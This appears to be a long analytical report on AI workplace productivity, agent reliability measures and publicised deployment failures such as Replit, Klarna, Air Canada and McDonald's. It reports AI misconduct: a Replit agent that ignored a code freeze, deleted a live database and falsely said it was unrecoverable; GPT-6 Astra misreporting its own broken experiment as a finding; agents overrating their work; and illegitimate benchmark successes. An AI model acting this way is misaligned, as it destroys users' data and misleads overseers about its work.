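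Two hours a week is a real saving, and much harder to dismiss than a survey answer. Just as important, the rest of people's work did not change. An employee can decide alone to spend less time on email, but other people have to agree to change who does what or how many meetings a team holds.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations where chatbots should be useful, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but Yotzov and colleagues summarise the study's estimated effects on earnings and employment as close to zero for both workers and workplaces as of 2024. Chatbots are therefore unlikely to have greatly changed how much labour these workplaces needed by then. Employers may still have gained, because a firm can become more productive without raising pay or cutting staff.

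All these trials tested assistants from 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than today's. A trial now would probably find larger time savings on individual tasks, and current assistants may be much better at spreadsheet work in particular. It's less clear that company results would improve, because what happens to the time saved depends mostly on things other than the model.

### How saved minutes disappear

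Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier example has 200 employees, most of them on the factory floor, and buys assistants for its 80 office staff. Half of the office staff use the tool regularly and save two hours a week each, slightly less than the British civil servants reported. The other half try it once or twice and then stop using it.

| | Hours a week | Share of all working hours |
|---|---|---|
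| All 200 employees, at 37.5 hours each | 7,500 | 100% |
| Time that 40 regular users save | 80 | 1.1% |
| Left after half goes into work that adds nothing to sales | 40 | 0.5% |
| Left after half of the remainder waits for a slower step | 20 | 0.3% |

The assumptions are invented, and other reasonable ones would give a different figure. But they show how regular users can honestly report that an assistant saves them more than 5% of their week while it adds only 0.3% to the company's output, close to the average that executives reported.

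The manufacturer's first problem is that the 80 hours saved are spread across 40 people in small amounts, such as three minutes on an email or ten on a set of meeting notes. The total is more than two full-time jobs, but none of the 40 people has become unnecessary. To turn the saved time into lower costs, a manager would have to regroup the work, perhaps by giving all the supplier correspondence to fewer people and not replacing the next person who leaves. Few managers will do that for a tool that costs a few hundred dollars per person.

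Much of the saved time then goes to other tasks. A buyer who finishes a report early may polish it, write a longer one or answer internal messages that could have waited. This may make the report clearer and get a colleague an answer sooner, but somebody has to read the longer report. Staff may also go home on time, as the workers in the randomised trial seem to have done. That benefits them and is arguably a good reason to keep the assistant, but it doesn't raise sales per employee.

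The remaining loss comes from **later steps that did not speed up**. For example, the manufacturer's four salespeople prepare price quotations for customers. Each quotation used to take two hours, so together they produced 15 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. An engineer has to spend half an hour on each quotation to confirm that the factory can make the items at the quoted price, so the engineer could also handle 15 a day.

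With the assistant, a quotation takes an hour and a half, so the salespeople can draft 20 a day, but the engineer still checks only 15. Either five unchecked drafts pile up every day or, more likely, the salespeople slow down. The assistant saves seven and a half hours a day, a full-time salesperson's worth, but the company's sales don't change because customers still receive 15 quotations a day and place about the same number of orders.

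To benefit from the time saved, the company can have three people write the 15 quotations and move the fourth to visiting customers, or it can get the engineer some help and send out 20. The second option is worthwhile only if enough customers want the extra quotations. Both require a manager to notice where the queue is and change somebody's job, which the software can't do. A better model that drafts a quotation in ten minutes wouldn't raise the engineer's limit.

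A company can easily check for this by recording how many quotations reach customers each week and how long each one waits for the engineer, both before buying the assistant and three months later. A staff survey about minutes saved would have shown excellent results at the manufacturer without revealing the problem.

### What the stall implies for delegation

A salesperson who uses an AI assistant is still responsible for every quotation, so the manufacturer hasn't delegated the work. Its unchanged results are poor evidence of whether delegation would succeed, because it never had an AI agent prepare quotations alone.

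Delegation could avoid some of these losses. If an agent handled every routine invoice from receipt to payment, it would free most of one clerk's job, which is time a manager could reassign, rather than minutes spread over an office. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) offers a little support. It links AI adoption in European countries between 2021 and 2025 with higher labour productivity, most strongly for image recognition and process automation, which tend to take over a step in the work. Higher productivity may partly drive adoption, since Yotzov and colleagues found that firms that were already more productive were more likely to use AI, but the link is still a reason not to judge all workplace AI by its chat assistants.

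But an agent would not speed up the engineer's checks. If it drafted 40 quotations a day, the factory would still send out only 15 until someone changed the checking process. Letting the agent send quotations without the engineer's check would remove the bottleneck, but a wrong price could then reach a customer.

The stall may also hide a reliability problem. People who catch an assistant in a few mistakes tend to stop using it for anything important, which looks like a lack of interest to an outsider. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives whose firms had not invested in AI commonly cited immature technology, uncertainty about what it could do, untrained staff and privacy concerns. Low use at the manufacturer could mean that the assistant gets part numbers wrong, or that nobody showed the staff how to connect it to the parts catalogue. The usage figures would be the same in both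 cases, but only the first would be a warning against giving an agent the same job.

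## Why a capable model can still be unreliable

Two agents with the same average score can fail in very different ways, and the manufacturer could safely give one far more work than the other.

### Two agents that are right 80% of the time

Suppose the manufacturer tests two agents on a thousand invoices, and each handles 80% correctly. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 800 invoices and always fails on the other 200. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success each time it tries any invoice. If the test runs each invoice only once, the manufacturer can't tell the two agents apart.

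Running each invoice several times can. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task in their study five times and calculated a score they call outcome consistency. For each task they take the share of runs that succeed, *p*, and compute (2*p* − 1)². The agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent therefore scores 1 and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. (With only five runs per task, the erratic agent would typically come out nearer 0.49, because luck makes some tasks look more consistent than they are.)

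A related measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* runs of a task. It is much stricter than pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of the *k* runs succeeds.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| All five runs succeed (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| At least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |

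A company that saw only the bottom row would buy the erratic agent, which is usually the wrong choice for delegation. If the steady agent's 200 failures are all foreign-currency invoices and credit notes, the clerk can keep those and hand over the other 800. The clerk can't divide the work this way with the erratic agent. Its errors are also harder to fix, because an engineer who reruns a failed invoice will usually see it succeed.

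The steady agent is better only if someone can recognise in advance which invoices it will get wrong. If its 200 failures have nothing visible in common, the clerk can't predict which new invoices it will get wrong either, although it will presumably fail again this month on invoices from the same suppliers as last month.

The erratic agent also has an advantage, because repeating its work can correct its mistakes. If its runs are independent, the manufacturer can process each invoice five times and take the majority result, which would be right about 94% of the time. The steady agent would just make the same mistakes five times. But voting only works on drafts, so the company would have to choose a result before it sends any payment.

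Real agents fall between fully consistent and fully erratic. GPT-5 gave mixed results on only about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours. Even if its results on that third were coin flips, its outcome consistency across all of these tasks would be at least 0.67, compared with 0 for a fully erratic agent that succeeds 50% of the time on average.

Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants became widespread despite their erratic behaviour because programmers review the suggestions and discard the wrong ones.

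### Measuring the rest of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues devised twelve metrics in all, covering robustness, predictability and safety as well as consistency.

One robustness metric tests whether rewording an instruction changes the result. The researchers generated five paraphrases of each task and divided the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording, capping the score at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. In their example, an AI travel agent books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM".

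One metric of predictability is **discrimination**, the chance that an agent stated higher confidence in a task it got right than in one it got wrong. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration, by contrast, measures whether tasks with a stated confidence of 80% succeed 80% of the time. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every invoice and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a clerk decide which invoices to check. A company that wants its agent to pass doubtful cases to a person needs good discrimination.

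The **safety** score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm results. A language model checks the record of each run for violations, such as refunding more than a customer paid. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, which ranges from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one.

The overall reliability score averages the first three parts and leaves safety out, because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe. That is sensible, but the safety score has a milder form of the same problem: it can rate two agents the same when no finance director would consider them equally safe. An agent that misfiles 100 costs in a thousand invoices, at a severity of 0.25 each, scores 0.975. So does an agent that sends 25 large payments to strangers, at a severity of 1 each.

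### Results for fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The oldest models include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In the second, τ-bench, an agent acts for an airline, talks to simulated customers and changes their bookings or issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 original airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

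Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Models from all three companies had similar scores, so a buyer couldn't have avoided the problem by switching vendors.

Consistency improved least. Even the newest models often failed on some runs of a task they could solve. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes them harder to audit even when the result is correct. The amount of computing they used also varied between identical runs, particularly on the GAIA benchmark. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and doesn't always pick the same one.

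Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail at random, with a probability of 20%, or changed the format of dates and data fields. Rewording the task reduced accuracy more. The leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The airline booking system in τ-bench allows only a few actions, so a slightly different interpretation of a request usually leads to the same action. On the open web, which models search for GAIA tasks, it can lead to a completely different search.

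The newest models were better calibrated, but not much better at picking out their own mistakes. This ability, called discrimination, improved somewhat on τ-bench and stagnated on GAIA, where some recent models did worse than their predecessors. For most models, even on τ-bench, keeping only the most confident answers was no better than keeping answers at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than random.

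The newest models were clearly safer, with far fewer violations and few serious ones. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the kind of error an invoice office most wants to avoid.

Reliability lagged behind accuracy partly because of how the study measures consistency. An agent with a 10% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, because the measure counts repeated failure as consistent. If the agent improves to 50% on every task, its score falls to 0. Rising capability on hard tasks can therefore lower consistency for a while, even though a user would notice only improvement. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions than on its easier ones, and the researchers think this is probably because the models kept failing the hardest ones.

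The benchmarks are also narrow. τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so one more success raises accuracy by almost four percentage points. The researchers ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent, and a better one might change the results. But they also turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allow it, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests.

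### Errors over many steps

Most delegated work takes many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, and a single wrong step ruins the result, a task with *n* steps succeeds with probability *q*^*n*.

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will fail most tasks that take a hundred steps. To succeed on 80% of them, it would need to get about 99.8% right at each step.

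This calculation underestimates the reliability of agents that notice and correct their errors. If the agent with a 1% error rate corrects nine of every ten mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes. Its success rate on a hundred-step task then rises from 37% to 90%.

How often agents catch an error depends heavily on the kind of error. When a tool times out, the agent gets an error message and can try again, and most models in the reliability study did so successfully. An agent that has picked the wrong supplier gets no such message. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a similar mistake in a trial at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. While running a pilot experiment on other models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not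 return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that agents doing freelance projects tended to overrate their own work. The center added a critic agent that opened the finished files and compared them with the client's brief. The first agent then revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Results improved, but most projects still fell short of professional quality.

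Steps can also fail together. If an agent misunderstands an instruction at the start, fifty later steps may be wrong for that one reason. Multiplying counts these as fifty separate chances to fail, so it overstates how often the whole task goes wrong. Using *q*^*n* to argue that long tasks are hopeless for agents therefore depends on showing that errors in that kind of work are independent and go unrepaired. Payments and sent emails often can't be reversed, so the calculation is much more accurate for them.

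### Time horizons

METR directly measures how an AI agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It runs the agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a skilled person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. Both are measured in human working time, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

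Across the individual models listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. Metavert also gives figures from a risk report that METR published in May 2026. The best public models of that February and March had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. The companies' unreleased models probably had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of three to four hours.

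According to Faisal, METR's November update estimated that leading models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means they succeed on half of such tasks, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% task lengths hasn't changed, they succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of roughly four to ten hours. That is still a lot of work for software to do alone, but a company that plans around a week of work would see about half of its week-long tasks fail.

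Few companies would accept one failure in five either. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. As a rough estimate, if the spring curve kept its shape, 95% success would require limiting tasks to about nine minutes. This extrapolates well beyond what METR measured and concerns software tasks, so it isn't a sound basis for planning an invoice system. But it does show how quickly the permitted task length can shrink as a company demands fewer errors.

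The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also evidence about how failures compound. If agents failed at a constant rate for each hour a task takes a human, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but it is actually shorter. Agents fail some short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, and they finish some long tasks that they would have failed if errors compounded steadily.

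Metavert infers from METR's similar trends at 50% and 80% that the gap between the two time horizons isn't closing. That is correct as a ratio, but it could mislead a buyer whose tasks stay the same length, because average success on those tasks rises as models improve. With the spring figures, once the 50% horizon has grown eightfold, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks where they used to succeed half the time. However, METR's 80% is only an average, so the agent's performance could be steady or erratic.

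The estimates are uncertain. The range for the 12-hour figure was 5 to 61 hours. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that its enlarged set of tasks contained relatively few that the latest models could not do, and a test with few hard tasks can't be used to find where models start to fail. When METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

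### Benchmarks of whole jobs

A company that delegates a project needs all of it to be good enough to use. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can meet that standard on real freelance work. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and they took professionals over 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. People compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

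Arguments that still rely on the 2.5% automation rate are badly out of date. That was the best agent's rate when the index came out in late 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), citing Anthropic's comparisons, reports that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% in November, roughly double GPT-6 Astra's 20.8%.

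The rise came from the agents' setup as well as from better models. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and the critic described above. A company that gives the same model only a chat window and a folder of files will probably get worse results.

In the centre's results on the index, success didn't fall as projects took professionals longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Models couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some jobs that take a person hours. A manager who delegates only short tasks because they seem safer may therefore choose badly outside software work.

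Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. Hong and colleagues stress that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that 65% of the work is ready to automate. The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at tasks that call for judgment. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

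Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models she tested met the employee standard, even though the two in the title lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

A simple calculation shows how a jump to 41% on freelance projects and a complete failure at Epoch could both happen. Suppose a project has ten requirements and the client rejects it if any one of them fails. If an agent meets each requirement 69% of the time, independently, it completes about 2.5% of projects. At 92%, it completes about 43%. A moderate improvement in each part of the work can therefore produce a large jump in finished projects. For the same reason, a model can be close to an employer's standard on most parts of a job and still complete none of it.

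Epoch has already handed some work over to AI. It dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. That success rate is enough for this task because a person can see at a glance whether a simple chart is right.

### Do the results still hold for newer models?

The newest models in the reliability study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which stronger models have since replaced. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, less than a sixth of Fable 5.2's score. A critic could reasonably doubt that measurements of GPT-5.5 are much use in judging an agent that a company would buy today.

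Reliability should also improve as models become more accurate, because an agent's average success mathematically limits how inconsistent it can be. An agent with an average success of *a* can't have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)² or a pass^5 below *a*^5. At an average of 80%, these minimums are 0.36 and 33%, which are the erratic agent's scores. They rise to 0.81 and 77% at an average of 95%, and to 0.96 and 95% at an average of 99%.

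Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable, but they reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep designing harder ones. This is a good answer for researchers but weaker for the manufacturer, whose invoices don't get harder every year. A model that handled those invoices erratically in the spring may be nearly flawless on them by winter, and the study's scores would not predict the change.

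Still, consistency and discrimination improved little over two years while accuracy rose a great deal, so it would be rash to assume that one more generation of models has fixed both. The mathematical guarantee also applies only under the test's conditions. A model that is 99% accurate on last year's invoices could do much worse when a supplier changes its layout. The guarantee also doesn't limit how much damage the remaining 1% can do. Epoch's November results show that the strongest models still fall short on some ordinary office work, but not whether they fail in the same places each time.

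The study's scores are therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but its method is easy to reuse. The manufacturer could run 200 old invoices through a new model five times each and count how many invoices get different results across runs. The clerk could review three such invoices, but sixty would mean the agent is erratic, even if its average score is high.

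## Deployments withdrawn after the AI made errors

Of the companies behind the six best-known AI failures in live use, only McDonald's clearly switched its system off, when it stopped using its automated order-taker in 2024. Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Taco Bell and Replit kept theirs, and Air Canada promised only to correct its chatbot. News reports often describe these cases as withdrawals because the companies rehired people, apologised or lost in court.

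Sinch's survey suggests that rollbacks are common and that leaked data and wrong answers are the main reasons, but few withdrawals from 2026 have been publicly identified, as companies have little reason to announce them. ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026) describes firms that quietly trim or pause their AI projects, and quotes a Gartner analyst who blames cost, unclear value and weak risk controls rather than errors. Stan reports in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (2026) that large technology companies pulled several features within days of launch around the end of July. Platforms were also turning against low-quality AI content that week, so some of the features may have worked as designed but been unpopular.

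In November, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) named Ford, which had used AI in quality control, among companies rehiring because AI had fallen short. Rehiring doesn't show that Ford stopped using AI, because the article also named Klarna, whose AI never stopped answering customers.

### Deleted databases

In April 2026 Cursor, an AI tool that writes and runs code, erased a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026). Someone watching the screen would have had almost no chance to intervene. When an action is that fast, a person has to be involved before it starts, for example through software that requires approval for every deletion.

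The apology is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will generate a plausible explanation whether or not that explanation is correct.

In a better-documented case from July 2025, an AI agent from Replit deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. He was building an application with the agent, which writes and runs software from plain-English instructions, and had told it to freeze all changes. The agent reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin tried Replit's restore function and it worked. If he had believed the agent, its false report would have done more harm than the deletion, because he would have given up data he could recover.

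Lemkin had delegated more than he intended, because his freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and the agent's permissions still let it change live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company then began separating test databases from live ones automatically and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything. Most of the other details come from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots.

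Replit never withdrew the agent. In September 2025 it released a successor that it said could work for up to 200 minutes without supervision.

### Customer service

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, handed much of its customer chat to an assistant developed with OpenAI. In 2024 it announced that the assistant was doing the work of 700 human agents, and shares in the call-centre company Teleperformance fell sharply. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality". He said Klarna would hire people so that customers could always reach a human agent.

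The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries the full interview, reports that Klarna's new hiring programme had two people in it. Siemiatkowski hoped its recruits would eventually replace the few thousand human agents whose work Klarna outsourced, not the AI assistant. Klarna also told Fortune (2025) that, apart from hiring these freelance agents, it was still not replacing employees who left. Many outlets nevertheless took the new hiring as an admission that the AI had failed.

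A week later Siemiatkowski denied any retreat. Kantrowitz reports in *Klarna CEO* (2025) that the assistant was handling 1.3 million requests a month, about two-thirds of all customer service chats. It could also explain why Klarna had denied a customer a service, which it couldn't do at launch. According to Klarna, customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, and it resolved chats in an average of two minutes instead of eleven.

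These are Klarna's own figures, and the comparison is biased towards the assistant because it handles simple questions, such as whether a payment went through, while people get the harder ones. The assistant would therefore be faster, and might score just as well with customers, even if it were much worse than people at disputes. For a fair comparison, Klarna would have to randomly assign similar questions to people and the assistant.

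Kate Leggett of Forrester told CX Dive (2025) that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna's assistant couldn't handle more nuanced questions, but Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction. Both could be true, because a small group of very frustrated customers barely changes an average satisfaction score.

Klarna claimed in late 2025 that the assistant had saved it $60 million. Its quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million within a year, but its active users had increased by 32% over the same period, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. Some of that fall may be due to the company's larger size rather than AI.

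Klarna has since given AI more to do. In its February results, Klarna (2026) credited AI with helping it cut operating expenses by 8% since late 2022 while revenue doubled. In a November press release, *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), the company opened a waiting list for an assistant that can find and buy products for customers. Klarna reversed only its neglect of human support. It has never published an error rate for the assistant, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the "lower quality" came from wrong answers.

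**Commonwealth Bank** is an even weaker example of AI error, because the bank did not say that its voice bot had given any wrong answers. In July 2025 it told Australia's Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 that it planned to replace with a voice bot for customer calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The union said that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the 45 cuts and apologised. In a statement to Information Age, it blamed its own assessment of the roles, which "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

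The bank's figures suggest that it misjudged its staffing. It claimed that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*, which is about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 people. The bank's contact centres employed about 2,400 people and received some 50,000 calls a day, which suggests that each person normally handled 20 to 30 a day. On that basis, the bot did the work of perhaps 15 or 20 people. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different dates and calls vary in length, but the bot would have had to take unusually long calls to replace 45 people.

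The bank also continued to automate customer service. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) describes a platform built with Microsoft, in use by July 2026, that handles more than two million conversations a month. A chatbot answers simple questions, fraud disputes follow a fixed procedure, and customers whose language suggests distress go to a specialist, who receives the conversation history. The bank says that about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. That figure doesn't show how many answers were right, and it could include customers who gave up. The bank also continued to cut jobs. *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (Information Age, 2026) reports the union's count of more than 1,000 jobs cut in 2026, though the bank says that over 500 of the affected staff moved to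 other roles.

The **Air Canada** chatbot, often cited as an example of AI inventing a policy, may not have used a language model. Jake Moffatt used it on 11 November 2022, nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal noted that the airline gave no information about what kind of system the chatbot was.

Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's website that said customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week of the first booking, but didn't get the reduced fare. In February 2023 an employee admitted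 that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada still refused to pay, arguing that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. He ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The technology site Ars Technica found no chatbot on Air Canada's website that week, but the airline did not confirm that it had removed one.

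Other tribunals don't have to follow a small-claims decision, but PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are also making businesses pay when chatbots invent answers that sound like policy.

### Drive-through orders

In 2021 McDonald's began testing an automated system that took customers' spoken orders and entered them for the kitchen, and it expanded the test with IBM to more than 100 American restaurants. Chris Kempczinski, the chief executive, told investors that year that the system got about 85% of orders right in ten Chicago restaurants and that staff had to step in on about a fifth. At those rates, a restaurant with 500 drive-through orders a day would have got about 75 wrong, and its staff would have had to step in on about 100.

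People make mistakes at drive-throughs too. SeeLevel HX, which sends mystery shoppers to American chains, found in 2021 that customers got the right order about 85% of the time. But the errors included kitchen mistakes, so the people taking the orders were presumably more accurate than the machine.

Customers posted videos of the system adding bacon to ice cream or ringing up hundreds of dollars of chicken nuggets. In June 2024 McDonald's told its restaurants to switch it off by late July. The company said the test had had some successes and that it wanted to explore voice ordering more broadly. It never publicly gave errors as the reason. Errors are a likely cause, given the 2021 figures, but the cost of the system or a better offer from another supplier could also explain the decision. By 2025 McDonald's was working with Google on AI for its restaurants, again including the drive-through.

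In August 2025, Taco Bell's technology chief, Dane Mathews, told the Wall Street Journal that the company was reconsidering where to use its AI ordering system, which had taken about two million orders at more than 500 restaurants. Customers had complained of errors and delays, and in one popular video a man ordered 18,000 cups of water, apparently to get a human to take over. Mathews said people might do better at busy restaurants with long queues. Taco Bell kept the system and planned to advise restaurants on when staff should monitor it or step in.

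### What the errors had in common

Several of the errors involved rare requests that a test on typical conversations could easily omit, such as a question about bereavement fares or an order for thousands of cups of water. Air Canada could have foreseen questions about bereavement fares because it already had a web page on bereavement travel, and a tester could have compared the chatbot's answers with that page. McDonald's system, by contrast, got many everyday orders wrong.

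Even a low error rate produces many errors at high volume. If Klarna's assistant got 1% of its 1.3 million monthly requests wrong, it would give 13,000 wrong answers a month. Automated errors can also repeat more than human errors usually do. An airline employee who misremembers the refund rules misleads the few callers they speak to, but a chatbot with a wrong rule in its text may mislead everyone who asks about it.

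Undoing the damage was harder for customers than for companies. Moffatt couldn't cancel a flight he had already taken, but Air Canada could have compensated him at any time with a few hundred dollars and chose to fight the claim. Replit had a working restore function. Companies may find it harder to undo the staff cuts that come with a rollout. CXM's *Most Enterprises Have Had to Pull a Live AI Agent Offline* reports that 35% of organisations in Sinch's survey said the main effect of losing an agent was a surge in work for human support staff. A company that has already laid off those staff has nobody to take the calls. Commonwealth Bank could reverse its decision cheaply because it did so within weeks.

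Customers usually found the error before the company did. Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, Lemkin found his database empty, and drive-through customers filmed their orders. This pattern is partly a selection effect, because the public rarely hears about errors that a company catches itself. At Commonwealth Bank, the staff noticed first because they were answering the extra calls.

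### Was the model at fault?

The model's unreliability is a convincing explanation for the harm if a more reliable model with the same task and permissions would have avoided it. Whether or not that is true, the company is at least partly to blame if the same model would have done no damage with tighter limits or an easier way to reach a person.

| Case | Would limits or a route to a person have helped? | Would a more reliable model have helped? |
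|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, a block on changing live data | Yes, if it had obeyed the freeze |
| Taco Bell's water order | Yes, a maximum quantity | Yes |
| McDonald's | Only partly, because staff already stepped in often | Yes |
| Air Canada | Probably not, because Moffatt did speak to an employee | Perhaps, but the kind of system is unknown |
| Klarna | Yes, for complicated questions | Yes, for the same questions |
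| Commonwealth Bank | No known error to prevent | No known error to prevent |

McDonald's voice-ordering rollout is the best evidence of a deployment failing because of the model itself. Early figures show that the system made too many mistakes, even though the task was narrow, the menu was fixed, and an employee could take over at any moment. The technology predates the widespread use of modern language models, so the result is poor evidence about what a voice agent could do today.

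Replit bears a larger share of the blame for its AI's errors than the other companies do for theirs. A human contractor with the same access could also have deleted the database by accident, which is why software firms have long kept test and live data apart. Replit responded by separating the two rather than by making the model more obedient. But the agent's behaviour was still a serious fault, because it disobeyed a clear instruction and then gave its user false information about the damage. A company can't prevent every false report with permission rules.

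Klarna and Commonwealth Bank adopted new models, but they also changed how they used AI. Klarna's assistant learned to handle harder questions, and the company promised customers access to people. Commonwealth Bank now automates far more conversations than its voice bot took in 2025, and it wrote fixed procedures for regulated matters and rules for passing customers to specialists. Neither company has published results that separate the effects of the new models from those of the other changes.

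Limits and handovers also cost money, because the company still has to pay people to handle the cases it doesn't delegate. If a fifth of orders need an employee, somebody has to listen all day. A business may therefore make its staff hard to reach, which saves money as long as customers don't leave. From 1 January, California will require businesses to try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

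Such a rule helps customers who know that the AI has failed them. It would have done little for Moffatt, who phoned Air Canada on the day of the chatbot conversation and asked an employee how large the discount would be. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply for it, and Moffatt had no reason to ask, because the chatbot had already answered that question clearly.

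## The cost of checking AI work

A person who checks an AI system's work can catch mistakes but will miss some, and checking takes time. Delegation saves time only if instructing the system, checking its output and dealing with its errors take less time in total than doing the task by hand.

### When delegation pays

For a single task, delegation pays on average if

*s* + *c* + (1 − *p*)[*d* *r* + (1 − *d*) *L*] < *h*

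- *h* is the time it takes to do the task oneself.
- *s* is the time it takes to instruct the system.
- *c* is the time it takes to check the result.
- *p* is the chance that the system gets the task right.
- *d* is the share of its errors that the check catches.
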